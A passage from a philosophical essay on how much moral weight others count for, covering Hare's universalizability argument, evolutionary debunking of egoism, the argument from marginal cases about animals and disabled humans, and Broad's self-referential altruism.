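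This stops B from making one particular judgment, but it doesn't tell him how to weigh A's freedom against his own money. Hare tried to supply the weights in *Moral Thinking* (1981). The central example, which Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, quotes at length, concerns a driver who can park only if he moves somebody else's bicycle. The cyclist would rather he left it alone. Hare gave no figures, but suppose the driver's preference for moving it has a strength of 5, and the cyclist's preference against has a strength of 2. The driver then reasons as follows:

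1. If he says he ought to move the bicycle, he has to accept the same judgment for an imaginary case in which he is the cyclist, with the cyclist's character and wants.
2. If he fully understands what it would be like to be the cyclist, he acquires a preference of strength 2 that nobody move the bicycle in that case.
3. Both preferences are now his, so he can weigh them as he would weigh two wants of his own. If the bicycle had belonged to him, he would have moved it without hesitation to get the parking space.
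4. Since 5 is more than 2, he ought to move the bicycle.

If the two strengths were reversed, the driver ought to leave it where it is. The weights are supposed to come from the strength of the preferences, once the driver has imagined both positions properly, so nobody has to assume at the start that the driver and the cyclist matter equally.

The second step relies on what the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection, the principle that if I fully know what I would prefer in some imaginary case, I must now have an equally strong preference about that case. Hare thought this followed from the meaning of "I", because to think of a person as myself is partly to take the side of his preferences. Rabinowicz doubts this. For example, I may know that I would enjoy causing pain if I were a sadist without now wanting my sadistic self to have his way. We could restrict the principle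 to preferences that are not corrupt, but then we would need a standard for which preferences are corrupt, and imagining them more vividly would not provide one.

The third step has a gap that Rabinowicz calls the No-Conflict Problem. The driver wants to move the bicycle in the real case, but wants it to stay put in the imaginary case where he is the cyclist. When a person's wants conflict, they usually concern the same situation. These two concern different situations, so he could satisfy both. They conflict only because universalizability requires him to give one answer for both cases, and it doesn't provide a way to reach that answer.

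### Finding one answer for three people

When only two people are involved, the driver can take the stronger preference and apply it to both cases. This gives the result Hare wanted, but it can fail when there is a third person. In an example from Rabinowicz, a teacher wants to cycle to his office (strength 4), while two waiting students want him to drive (strengths 3 and 2). The students' preferences together outweigh his, but he compares his preference with each student's in a separate imaginary case, and his is stronger in both.

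Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg suggested another method. The teacher starts with three preferences about cycling, +4, −3 and −2, one for each position. He has to replace them with a single value for all three positions while changing them as little as possible. If he measures the change by ordinary straight-line distance, which involves squaring each difference, the closest single value is the average, −⅓, so he should drive. If he instead adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them (city-block distance), the closest value is the middle one, −2. He should still drive, but the two measures do not always agree.

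The table compares the methods and adds a second case, in which the teacher badly wants to cycle (+6) and the students barely mind (−1 each).

| How he reaches a single answer | +4, −3, −2 | +6, −1, −1 |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest single preference wins | Cycle | Cycle |
| Straight-line distance (the average) | Drive | Cycle |
| City-block distance (the middle value) | Drive | Drive |

Each method gives the teacher one prescription that he can apply whichever of the three people he imagines being, but only the average always agrees with utilitarianism. The middle value can favor two people who barely care over one who cares a great deal. Rabinowicz admitted that he could not explain why squaring the differences gives the utilitarian answer. It puzzled him because squaring penalizes large departures from any one person's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians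 don't share.

He also describes a proposal by Daniel Elstein that stays closer to Hare. The teacher first turns each preference into a moral consideration that applies in every position. One favours cycling with a strength of 4, and two oppose it with strengths of 3 and 2. He then adds them up, gets −1, and drives. This closes the gap because all three considerations now apply to the same case. It gives everyone equal weight if Conditional Reflection is true and moral considerations combine by simple addition, but neither assumption follows from the requirement to judge like cases alike.

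Singer defended versions of Hare's argument for many years, but wrote in 2011 that he no longer thought the argument defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Hare says future generations are unlikely to accept his theory as logically valid.

### Mackie's three stages

J. L. Mackie thought that people run together several different things when they talk about universalizing. In *Ethics* (1977), he distinguished three stages:

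- **Ignoring merely numerical differences.** The fact that one person is me and another is somebody else makes no moral difference in itself.
- **Putting oneself in the other person's place.** I imagine having their wealth, strength or social position, but I keep my own tastes and ideals.
- **Giving weight to other people's tastes and ideals.** I also take account of what matters to them, even if it would not matter to me.

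The first stage has the best claim to be a matter of logic, since a judgment based only on a person's identity would hardly be a moral judgment. But it rules out little. Sidgwick's egoist passes it when he says that everybody should pursue their own happiness, and Singer's warrior passes it too.

At the second stage, the warrior must imagine being weak. If she finds she would object to going hungry, she may give up her rule. But suppose she says she would deserve fewer nuts if she were weak, and means it. Then she has applied her rule to herself without contradicting it. We could still tell her that a rule has to be tolerable from every position in the tribe. That requirement seems reasonable, but it is a principle of fairness, and she can reject it while applying her own rule to everyone.

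The bicycle example shows what the third stage adds. If the driver has no interest in bicycles and imagines owning this one while keeping his own tastes, he wouldn't mind somebody moving it. To give the cyclist's preference its full weight, he has to imagine minding as much as the cyclist does. Hare included this from the start by telling the driver to take on the cyclist's wants, and Singer did so by imagining himself living each person's life in turn. But a driver could consistently hold that people who fuss over bicycles, including himself if he were one, should put up with a little inconvenience. To reach Hare's conclusion, he needs the further moral premise that preferences deserve weight in proportion to their strength, whoever has them and whatever they are for.

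This premise is hardest to accept when the preferences are moral ideals. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare conceded that a Nazi could be consistent if he was devoted enough to his ideal to want to be killed himself should he turn out to be Jewish. Later, in *Moral Thinking*, Hare treated such an ideal as one more preference, which could prevail only if it outweighed the preferences of all its victims. That gives the right answer about the Nazi. But the Nazi would say that he is not reporting a taste, and that the strength of his feelings has nothing to do with whether his ideal is correct. His view is monstrous because of what he wants to do to people, and he could want it consistently. People with decent ideals can also object to having them treated as preferences. Someone who refuses to push a stranger to his death thinks the refusal would be justified even if he felt less strongly about it.

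Even a person who gives weight to everyone's ideals has to decide how to combine them. Mackie (1984), in *Rights, utility, and universalization*, objected that Hare's kind of utilitarianism adds people's interests together and fails to respect that they are separate people. He proposed to start from basic rights, such as rights to life, health and liberty, which would protect each person's interests more than counting them in a total does. Hare replied, in a paper also called *Rights, utility, and universalization* (1984), that critics who insist on a right to equal concern should not complain when utilitarians show it by giving "equal weight to the equal interests of everybody". But giving interests equal weight doesn't by itself commit us to adding them up. A theory of rights can give everybody the same protection and still forbid us to sacrifice one person for a larger total.

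### The amoralist and the overriding "ought"

Hare's argument applies only to people who make moral judgments. In the story about debt, B can escape it by saying "I am going to have A jailed" without claiming that he ought to. An amoralist does what he likes and never makes moral judgments about himself or anybody else. As a result, if C has him jailed, he can say that he hates it but not that it is wrong. Hare admitted that this position was consistent. His reasons against it were mostly prudential, since people who have had a moral upbringing tend to do better in life.

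Singer described a person much like the amoralist. This person makes self-interest his overriding principle and uses moral reasoning in public only to impress others. He is a hypocrite, but his hypocrisy is part of a consistent plan. Singer thought few people would choose such a life, because deceiving even one's friends is a strain, and because people who aim only at their own pleasure often fail to find it. These are reasonable generalizations, but they give someone who finds hypocrisy easy and enjoys himself no reason to change.

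Most people do make moral judgments, and for them Hare's argument, if it works, fixes the relative weights. It also requires the driver to count himself as one person among the others. Whether it fixes λ depends on whether he acts on the result. Suppose the parking space is worth 2 to him and the cyclist objects with a strength of 5. Under Hare's method, he ought to leave the bicycle alone. But if his λ is only 0.1, he will still prefer to move it. The method of weighing doesn't rule out his agreeing that he ought to leave it and then parking anyway.

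Hare ruled this out by claiming that moral judgments are overriding. As Rabinowicz explains, a moral judgment in Hare's sense is a universal prescription that the person treats as taking priority over any others. A driver who sincerely judges, in this sense, that he ought to leave the bicycle will leave it if he can, which is the choice he would make with λ at 1. The overall weight of other people's interests therefore enters through Hare's account of moral judgment, after the imagining and balancing are done.

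This account is hard to reconcile with people like Mary, who thinks that animals' interests matter but changes nothing about how she lives. Hare would have to say that she is unable to change, or that she doesn't mean it in the full sense when she says she ought to. It seems at least as natural to say that she means it but cares more about other things. If so, moral judgments are not always overriding, and people can accept Hare's weights while keeping a low λ. If Hare was right about Mary, she has not yet made the judgment that would commit her to changing, and his argument fixes λ only for people who already let morality take priority.

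### Debunking egoism

Singer came to think he needed objective reasons, which people have regardless of what they want. In his example, a man who is about to spend a month on an island without a dentist feels a toothache coming on. The man has a reason to see a dentist today, even if he cares only about avoiding discomfort in the next hour. If people have objective reasons of this kind to help strangers, the amoralist has them too, even if he refuses to say "ought".

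The obstacle was Sidgwick's dualism, on which reason supports self-interest as firmly as it supports benevolence. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argued that evolutionary theory can resolve it in favour of impartiality, and they developed the argument in their book *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They used a debunking argument, which undermines the justification for a belief by tracing it to a process that would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Put briefly:

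1. Evolution favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, so it can explain why self-interest seems so compelling to us.
2. It cannot explain in the same way why careful thinkers believe that one individual's good matters no more than another's, because acting on that belief does not help them to have more descendants.
3. Evolution did favour a general ability to reason, and beings who can reason may be able to grasp moral truths much as they grasp mathematical ones.
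4. So the principle of benevolence keeps its justification, while egoism loses the one it seemed to have.

This would mean that reason requires λ to be 1. People might still not act on that requirement, just as the man with the toothache can have a decisive reason to see the dentist and still not go.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objected that the argument seems to be directed at the wrong view. Rational egoism holds that a person has reason to promote only his own good, but natural selection would be more likely to produce people who favour themselves and also care about their children and allies, since a pure egoist would have done badly in a small, close-knit community. Evolution might even explain why most people reject egoism. Singer had argued similarly in 1981 that creatures who considered only their own interests would leave fewer descendants than those who also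 considered their relatives.

Kahane's main objection would apply even if evolution did explain egoism. The principle of benevolence requires us to give everyone's good equal weight, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. For that we need other beliefs, such as the belief that suffering is bad. Evolution can explain this belief more easily than almost any other, because animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to undermine egoism, it should undermine this belief too. In the formula, we would have equal w's and a λ of 1, but no justified beliefs about the u's, so we wouldn't know how to benefit anyone. If we can defend our belief about suffering despite its origins, an egoist may be able to defend egoism in the same way.

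De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this problem. They replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, no theory would have the advantage of being the only one to survive debunking, and one of them might still be true. Kahane answered with the example of cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because somebody brainwashed them. They shouldn't simply resume their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think that he is great at all.

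In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from a paper by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Crisp (2025) argues that egoism can resist debunking at least as well as benevolence. Being good at arithmetic helped our ancestors, and that doesn't make us doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cited agreement on benevolence among Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers. Crisp replies that those traditions' teachings about helping others are mostly far from an impersonal principle of maximizing welfare. An egoist could point out that the same traditions usually allow or even require some self-love.

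Singer and de Lazari-Radek also followed Sidgwick in treating "ethically required" as equivalent to "required by decisive practical reasons", on the ground that it would be strange if an act could be one without being the other. This equivalence would play the role that overridingness played for Hare, but in terms of reasons. *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* grants some plausibility to half of it, the claim that an act is ethically required only if the agent has decisive reason to do it. But an egoist can accept that claim and conclude that if he has no decisive reason to make a sacrifice, ethics doesn't require him to make it.

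Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's dualism but now leans towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, for different reasons. He imagines visiting two planets. On the first, rational beings throw away well-being for no reason. On the second, they give no special weight to their own good and readily sacrifice it for others. He finds the first group more open to the charge of irrationality, so he is more confident that well-being matters than that it matters whose it is. He also suspects that egoism depends on a common-sense idea of the self that may not survive philosophical scrutiny.

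If Crisp is right about the second planet, a person has no reason to prefer her own good merely because it is hers, and λ should be 1 when nothing else is at stake. But he says the principle of maximizing happiness holds other things being equal, and he allows that rights, desert or loyalty to friends and relatives might outweigh it. His confidence in the principle also comes from an intuition about what is worth having, since the beings on the first planet could waste well-being and still be perfectly consistent.

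## Animals, infants and unequal weight: the argument from marginal cases

Hare and Singer used the nature of moral reasoning to try to work out how much each being counts. The argument from marginal cases starts more modestly, from the protection that most people already give to babies and to humans with severe cognitive disabilities. Some philosophers prefer to call it the argument from species overlap, which avoids describing anyone as marginal.

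The full argument has five steps:

1. Some humans can't reason, speak or make moral choices any better than some animals can.
2. The protection a being deserves depends on its own mental capacities, and not on its species or its relationships.
3. So if those humans deserve a certain protection, animals with similar capacities deserve it too.
4. Those humans do deserve it.
5. So those animals deserve it.

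Steps 1 to 3 are the conditional version, which concludes that if the humans deserve protection, so do the animals. A person could accept all three steps and conclude that neither group deserves it. Adding steps 4 and 5 gives the categorical version, which concludes that the animals do deserve protection. Most people find step 4 so obvious that they hardly notice adding it, but the first three steps don't support it.

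Infants are the most familiar example. Jeremy Bentham, quoted in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson, 1999), thought a full-grown horse or dog far more rational than a baby a day, a week or even a month old. But most babies will learn to reason, and someone could hold that this potential distinguishes them from animals. That answer doesn't cover humans who will never be able to reason or who have permanently lost the ability, so the argument depends most on them.

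### Fred's puppies

Norcross's *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (2004) leads up to the argument with a story about a man called Fred, who keeps 26 puppies in small wire cages in his basement. He slices off their noses and paws without anaesthetic, and butchers them when they are 26 weeks old. At his trial, he explains that a car accident damaged the gland that produced a hormone he needs to enjoy chocolate. Puppies produce the hormone if they suffer enough, and each one supplies him for a week. He takes no pleasure in their pain and would gladly get the hormone some other way.

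Almost everybody condemns Fred. Norcross points out that people who buy factory-farmed meat also get a more enjoyable meal through the severe suffering of animals, and he looks for a difference that would excuse them. They pay others to do the work, but Fred would be no better if he had hired someone. They don't intend the suffering, which is only a side effect of cheap farming. But we could change the story so that the puppies' pain is a side effect of producing the hormone, and Fred would still be to blame.

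A shopper might object that Fred could save his puppies, whereas her giving up chicken won't change how many chickens the poultry industry raises. Norcross answers with invented figures. Suppose the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people give up chicken, and each of them used to eat 25 chickens a year. The shopper then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut of 250,000 chickens a year, which is equivalent to sparing 25 a year for certain. This assumes that we should judge her by the harm she can expect to cause, but we often judge people that way, as when we blame an airline for flying with broken emergency exits even though the passengers probably won't need them.

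The shopper could also say that puppies are special. Norcross doubts that puppies have any morally relevant trait that no farm animal has. Even if they do, the argument from marginal cases can be applied to dogs. Fred could have bought puppies that lacked the trait, and telling the jury that he had chosen only stupid and disloyal ones would not help his defence.

People do feel more sympathy for puppies. Before the 2002 World Cup, several England footballers protested to the South Korean government about the treatment of dogs and cats raised for food there, but made no similar protest about factory farms in England. If sympathy determined what was wrong, Fred would have done nothing wrong in a country where nobody cared about dogs. Norcross concludes that only a difference between two animals could justify a difference in how we react to them.

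Norcross's argument has two premises: it is wrong to torture puppies for the sake of taste, and if that is wrong, so is supporting factory farming. But a reader who is certain that factory farming is acceptable can accept the second premise and conclude that Fred did nothing wrong. Norcross calls this the Texan's challenge, and says that some of his audiences have responded this way. They remained unwilling to torture puppies, but decided that their reluctance was a sentimental preference and that morality did not require it. The woman who loves dogs could level down in the same way, by deciding that her concern for them had never been a moral matter.

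Logic gives no reason to prefer either direction of the argument. The story helps Norcross because readers judge the treatment of the puppies wrong before they learn what that judgement would require of them. He expects a few readers to anticipate the conclusion and refuse to condemn Fred.

### What a successful argument transfers

In the formula V = G + λ(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …), the argument requires an animal and a human with similar capacities to have the same weight w. Suppose a typical adult has a weight of 1. Someone who also gives severely disabled humans a weight of 1 must give the same weight to animals with similar capacities. If she gives those humans 0.4 or zero, the animals get the same. Most people say that all humans count equally, so for them the argument leads to something close to Singer's equal consideration of interests. That result depends on their existing belief in human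 equality, which the argument does not support.

The comparison with Fred transfers even less. Suppose six months of torment causes a puppy 1,000 units of suffering, and a week of chocolate gives Fred 10 units of pleasure. To condemn him, we need only think that a unit of the puppy's suffering counts for more than one-hundredth as much as a unit of his pleasure. If the same figures hold for a pig and a week of bacon, somebody who thinks that pigs count for a fiftieth as much as humans has to condemn the bacon too. The verdict on Fred sets only a very low minimum for how much animals count, but that is enough to rule out a great deal of suffering for the sake of taste.

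This minimum applies to overall weight as well as relative weight, because Fred was choosing between the puppies and his own enjoyment. A woman who says he ought to have given up chocolate has judged that an animal's suffering should come before an agent's pleasure. If she sees no relevant difference between his case and hers, she has to make the same judgment about her own enjoyment of bacon. Consistency can therefore extend an overall weight from a case where somebody else would have to give something up to one where she would. It doesn't commit her to a higher standard than the one she applied to Fred, and she may accept the judgment but keep buying bacon, as Hume would have expected.

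If a dog lover already cares slightly about pigs, accepting the comparison with puppies gives pigs more relative weight without changing which beings she cares about.

Norcross went further. He thought the deeper mistake was to confuse moral agents, who can have duties, with moral patients, to whom duties are owed. In his view, the ability to reason explains why we can blame a person and not a dog, but not why a person's pain should matter more. If he is right, animals should have the same weight as typical adults, and we can reach that conclusion without mentioning disabled humans. But his argument depends on a claim about which differences are relevant, and someone could deny that claim without contradicting herself.

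### Accepting the parity and lowering the protection

R. G. Frey, a utilitarian philosopher who defended medical experiments on animals, accepted that animals and humans with similar capacities should be treated alike, and he thought that animals count morally. In *Animals* (2003), he discusses a child who burns a hamster alive, and finds it almost perverse to deny that the hamster's pain is central to what is wrong with this. The child might also go on to burn other children, but the hamster's pain matters whether or not that happens.

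Frey thought that the value of a life depends on its quality, and that an adult human's life is usually much richer than an animal's. But he found nothing that guarantees every human life more value than every animal life. He was also unwilling to give up the medical benefits of experimenting on animals, so he concluded, with great reluctance, that the same benefits could justify experiments on some humans whose quality of life is lower than the animals'.

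Frey at least acknowledged the troubling implications of his position. Many defenders of animal research rely on the superior abilities of humans and then ignore those abilities when a particular human lacks them, which Frey refused to do. He showed that accepting the conditional argument doesn't commit anyone to treating animals better.

Most people would reply that they are far more certain that experimenting on severely disabled people is wrong than that experimenting on animals is acceptable. They would give up the experiments, or the claim that only capacities matter, before they gave up that conviction. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on how confident they are in each belief, since Frey's beliefs are consistent too. One might be able to protect these humans on the ground that using them would cause outrage, but that protection would last only as long as the outrage.

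A different reply uses Frey's own view of pain. If a hamster's suffering matters as a child's does, then the richness of human lives bears mainly on killing and does little to justify painful experiments on animals. Frey could even give everyone the same weight w and explain the lower protection by differences in u, as in the choice between saving a human and saving a rabbit, and a disabled person's headache would still count as much as anyone else's.

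### Animals that count, but count less

In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Shelly Kagan rejects unitarianism, the view that all beings that count morally have the same moral status. He argues that the features that make a being count, such as its psychological capacities, come in degrees, so we should expect a being with more of them to count for more unless something prevents it. People would then count for more than animals, and dogs for more than fish.

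Part of the case for hierarchy rests on a principle of fairness that many people accept: helping someone matters more the worse off they are. A mouse's life contains much less well-being than almost any human's, so if mice had equal status, the principle would imply that we should help mice before poor people. Arneson, who finds the principle attractive for choices between people, agrees that it gives implausible results when we compare people with animals. Giving animals a lower status would avoid the problem. A unitarian could instead reject the principle, as utilitarians do, and add up benefits regardless of who is worse off.

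Kagan accepts that humans whose impairments are so severe that they are not persons in his sense have a lower status than other humans. He softens this with an idea he calls modal personhood. A severely impaired human could have been a person, and he thinks this gives her a somewhat higher status than an animal with the same capacities. For example, a typical adult might have a weight of 1, the impaired human 0.6 and the animal 0.4, although Kagan doesn't propose any figures. He admits that most people will find the impaired human's lower status hard to accept, but he thinks the alternatives are even less plausible.

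If modal personhood matters, an animal and a human with the same capacities can have different weights, so the argument from marginal cases fails as it stands. But it is hard to see why something that might have happened should affect how much a being's pain matters now. Kagan also needs to explain why the possibility of being a person is close enough to count for the human but too remote for the animal. He imagines a golden retriever that becomes a person after taking a "supervitamin". If any possibility were enough, every dog would count as a modal person. He could say the supervitamin is too far-fetched to count, but some humans have genetic conditions that made typical development impossible from conception, and something fairly far-fetched would have had to happen for them to become persons too.

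Kagan insists that hierarchy does not excuse factory farming. He calls our treatment of animals "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and says that animals count for far more than we ordinarily acknowledge. This fits the figures for Fred: if a pig had a weight of only 0.1, 1,000 units of its suffering would still matter as much as 100 units of human suffering, which is much more than a week of bacon is worth. A person who accepts hierarchy may therefore still have to care much more about pigs than she did before.

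### Ranking humans above animals but not above each other

Arneson saw a further difficulty for anyone who thinks humans count for more than animals because of their mental abilities. Those abilities also vary among humans. If greater intelligence puts humans above chimpanzees, it seems it should also put some typical adults above others. He called this the Singer Problem, after Peter Singer, who had raised it against people who claim a special status for humans. Solving it requires a principle that ranks humans above animals because of their abilities but ranks all human persons as equals.

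One approach is to set a threshold. John Rawls proposed that anyone with a sufficient capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good in life is entitled to equal justice, and that having more of these capacities makes no difference. Arneson compares this kind of view to a rule that only people over six feet tall are first-class citizens. If height is so important, it is unclear why it should stop mattering at six feet. We could make the boundary a wide grey area, so that no tiny difference determined anyone's status, but we would still have no reason to ignore the differences among people above it.

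Other philosophers have looked for a trait that doesn't come in degrees. Harry Frankfurt thought that a person is a being with second-order volitions, which are desires about which of one's own desires should move one to act. An addict has one if he wants his desire to stay sober to override his craving. A being either has such desires or doesn't, but Arneson doubts that this difference matters enough. He imagines two kinds of deer that are alike except that one kind, when in heat, briefly feels revulsion against its desire to graze. It would be absurd to call only that kind persons.

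Kant based human dignity on the capacity to set ends for oneself and to choose what is right. Perhaps everyone who can set ends at all has this capacity equally, even if some choose more wisely. Arneson replies by imagining a creature that sets itself one end every ten years, which is always to have lunch. It has the capacity to set ends, but few people would treat it as our equal. The ability that impresses us in persons is choosing sensibly between complicated alternatives, and some people are better at that than others. People also differ in how kind or conscientious they are, so basing equality on moral character instead of intelligence doesn't help.

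Jeff McMahan tried to address a related problem by measuring misfortune against a being's own potential. A rhinoceros can't read Tolstoy, but it isn't unfortunate, because it never had the potential to. By the same measure, a person born with severe cognitive disabilities may not be unfortunate either. Arneson objects that this measure gives gifted people stronger claims than others. Suppose a brilliant and charming heiress has an accident that leaves her with ordinary abilities. She can still expect a good life, but she is now further below her potential than a poor man who never had much talent is below his. McMahan's measure counts her as more unfortunate than him, so society might have to tax him to compensate her.

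Kagan calls his version of the difficulty the problem of normal variation. He suggests judging moral rules by how well they would work for people with our limited knowledge and motivation. We would make too many mistakes if we had to estimate everyone's exact status, so the best rules would probably have only about half a dozen levels of status. Species would usually determine an animal's level, and all typical adult humans would share one level. These rules might put all but the most severely impaired humans on that level too, partly because we are poor at judging their capacities and partly because we may be unable to treat them as we treat animals.

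This gives typical adults equality, but for reasons that many of them would find disappointing. Arneson considers a similar proposal, that human equality is a useful practical guide because we are bad at measuring people's abilities and prejudiced when we try. He doubts that this captures what people believe. The law gives equal protection to people with severe dementia even when their mental state is clear. If we gave disabled humans a higher status because we can't bring ourselves to treat them badly, their status would depend on how other people happened to feel.

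Arneson didn't find a solution. He thought this counted somewhat in favour of utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to equal interests and so doesn't need to rank beings. A utilitarian could still favour a genius over an ordinary person if the genius has richer interests, but the difference would then be in their utilities (the u's).

The Singer Problem shows that consistency can challenge how much weight we give some individuals relative to others, whoever we include in moral concern. If a man says pigs count for less because they are less intelligent, his reason implies that his less intelligent neighbours also count for less. He can accept this ranking of humans, stop discounting pigs, or look for another reason to discount them.

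### Species and relationships

Many people would say that other reason is that disabled humans are human. Carl Cohen, who defended animal research, argued that we don't test humans one by one for the capacity to make moral judgments. In a passage that Norcross quotes, he wrote that "the issue is one of kind". Humans are the kind of being that makes moral judgments, and a person who can't make them because of a disability is still that kind of being. This fits the way we think about disability, since we think a child who never learns to speak has missed something that most children have, but we don't think this about a dog.

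Norcross replies by imagining a trial in the afterlife where four of the five male defendants are guilty. Saint Peter sends the fifth to hell too, although he is innocent, because guilt is the normal condition for men in this trial. If a trait is important enough to decide what happens to someone, it seems wrong to ignore whether he has it. Cohen could answer that rights are more like citizenship than guilt, since people can be citizens without passing a test. He would then have to explain why being human matters apart from the abilities that most humans have. The child's misfortune may be a good reason to give her extra help, but it doesn't explain why her pain should count for more than a pig's.

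Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, denied that we need such an explanation. He thought there was no cosmic point of view from which humans are more or less important than other animals, but that they are more important to us. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking about their abilities.

Williams also thought this preference differs in structure from racism and sexism. When racists had to defend themselves, few relied on the bare fact that somebody was black. They made further, false claims about intelligence or character. People who say "it's a human being" usually have no further claim to make, and it is hard to see how one about language or technology would explain why we may eat cows but not each other. He recognized that critics might see this lack of a further reason as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes.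 Julian Savulescu objected that Williams underestimated the similarity to racism and ignored how arbitrary species membership is. Christopher Grau, in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against these objections.

Williams imagined superior but disgusting visitors from outer space to suggest that we can side with those who share our form of life without justifying it. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of university teaching notes, raises the question of whether partiality always needs a justification, since it rejects equality. The notes also point out that Williams thought we should care about nonhumans. On his view, then, animals count morally, but humans count for more to human agents.

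Even if loyalty to our species is reasonable, it may not protect disabled humans as firmly as most people want. Arneson made this point against Robert Nozick, who had suggested that each species of persons might be entitled to favour its own members. Arneson imagines a Martian who would rather save ten ordinary humans than one Martian with dementia. It would be very odd to tell him that morality requires him to save his fellow Martian. If loyalty to one's own species is optional, though, humans who lack that loyalty have no duty to put a disabled person before a pig, and most people believe that everyone has that duty.

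Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, based the duty on relationships. She compared belonging to the human species to belonging to a family, where parents don't check a child's abilities before deciding whether she matters. Kittay thought every human has a claim to care because every human is some mother's child. She also complained that philosophers who compare people like her daughter with animals often know little about what these people can do. If she is right, some of the comparisons fail at the first step of the argument. Jonathan Herring takes a similar approach. According to Fasel's *More Equal Than Others*, he starts from humans with profound disabilities and concludes that relationships of care and interdependence produce the highest moral status.

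Defenders of a relational view have to explain the moral status of people whom nobody loves. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock suggested that we feel a special obligation to disabled members of our own species, partly because we can think "that could be me". Norcross responds by imagining a new birth defect that causes severe cognitive disability and green skin, and prevents any emotional bond between parent and child. People might feel very little for these children, but their skin colour and their parents' indifference can't make their suffering matter less.

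Kittay can reply that a neglected child is still some mother's child and has a claim to care that nobody is meeting. Fasel notes that some relational theories of animal ethics similarly protect even solitary animals such as wolverines, because under these theories all relational beings matter, however few relationships they have. This approach protects the green-skinned children, but it also makes it harder to exclude pigs, which form bonds with their young and with each other. To give pigs less weight, a relational theorist has to say that only relationships with humans count. The dog lover's own dog would then have more weight than a pig, but a stray would have more only if people had some special relationship with dogs in general.

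We can use species to decide what a being deserves without favouring humans. Fasel proposes that the law could grant rights to animals one species at a time. For example, a society might give chickens the rights to life, bodily integrity and family life, but give tigers, which live alone, only the first two.

If species or relationships are relevant differences, people who protect disabled humans and eat pigs may not have been inconsistent, and consistency then gives them no reason to extend moral concern to pigs. Consistency can also narrow moral concern, through levelling down. Someone who decides that her horror at Fred was mere sentiment, for example, may stop including puppies in her moral concern. The argument from marginal cases is sure to widen someone's moral concern only if they refuse to lower the protection of disabled humans and agree that neither species nor relationships can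 justify giving animals less.

| Position | Domain | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Norcross | Includes animals that can suffer | Similar interests count equally, whether or not the being can reason |
| Norcross's Texan | May exclude puppies along with pigs | Lowers puppies to the level of pigs and keeps humans far above both |
| Frey | Includes animals that can suffer | Pain matters in animals as in humans, but some human lives get less protection than they do now |
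| Kagan | Includes animals | Animals count less than persons, with severely impaired humans probably in between |
| Arneson | Leaves it open | Finds no principle based on abilities that ranks humans above animals and equal to one another |
| Cohen | Includes all humans and gives animals no rights | All humans rank above animals, whatever their abilities |
| Williams | Can include animals | Humans count for more to other humans |
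| Kittay | Includes all humans and leaves animals open | Human relationships, not abilities, determine what we owe disabled humans |

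## The case that favouring one's own is consistent

A mother buys her daughter a bicycle with money that could have paid for medicine for children she will never meet. She can defend this by saying that everyone may give extra weight to their own children. Her rule permits a form of partiality, which means giving extra weight to oneself or to one's own family, group or projects.

The rule that parents should give extra weight to their own children passes the test of universalizability because it names no individual. If a mother said instead that everyone should give extra weight to her daughter, she would have to explain what was so special about the girl. A neighbour who buys a bicycle for his son is following the same rule as she is, although their aims differ, so she has no complaint against him for leaving her daughter out.

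The friend who asked about dogs and pigs would find it harder to show that this mother is inconsistent. The dog lover struggled to find a relevant difference between the animals, but the mother can immediately say that this child is hers. We can still ask whether that difference deserves so much weight, but she has not contradicted herself by giving it some.

### Broad's circles

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad thought that most people hold a view like the mother's. In *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, he contrasted it with "neutralism", the theory that nobody has any special duty to himself or to anyone else, and that each of us should produce the best balance of good over bad experiences among all conscious beings. Replying to Moore's attack on egoism, Broad argued that an egoist can admit that another man's good experience is just as good as his own, and deny only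 that he has any direct duty to produce it. A parent can say the same about other people's children.

Broad called the common-sense view self-referential altruism. It is altruistic because it often requires a person to sacrifice his own happiness for others, and self-referential because the people with the strongest claims on him are those who have some special relation to him. Broad pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with parents, children and benefactors in the nearest, and strangers and animals, who are owed only "common humanity", in the outermost. On this view, a person should give up a good deal to bring his parents a moderate benefit, but he has no duty to give up much for a stranger, even if the stranger would gain a lot.

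Broad's best evidence that favouring one's own is more than bias came from war. An Englishman thinks he should be ready to die for England, but he also thinks a German should be ready to die for Germany, even when that is bad for England. The saner citizens of both countries accept this even while fighting each other. Broad took this to suggest a genuine but limited obligation, since someone merely prejudiced in favour of England would hardly approve of Germans who fought against it. But their agreement shows only that they apply the rule consistently, not that the rule is a good one. Duellists may likewise respect each other for turning up even if duelling is a bad practice.

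He also defined the urgency of obligations in an unusual way. A father's obligation to his son is more urgent than his obligation to a stranger if he should secure a certain minimum for his son before he considers the stranger at all. The higher the minimum, the greater the urgency. Under this rule, no benefit to the stranger counts until the son has his minimum, whereas if the father only gave his son a larger fixed weight, a large enough benefit to the stranger would outweigh it. Both rules are universal, but they can require very different things of the father.

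### One thought too many

Bernard Williams thought asking for a rule at all could be a mistake. In *Persons, Character and Morality*, he discussed a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of them his wife. A moral theorist might defend him by saying that in situations of this kind it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams objected that a man who needed this justification would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife.

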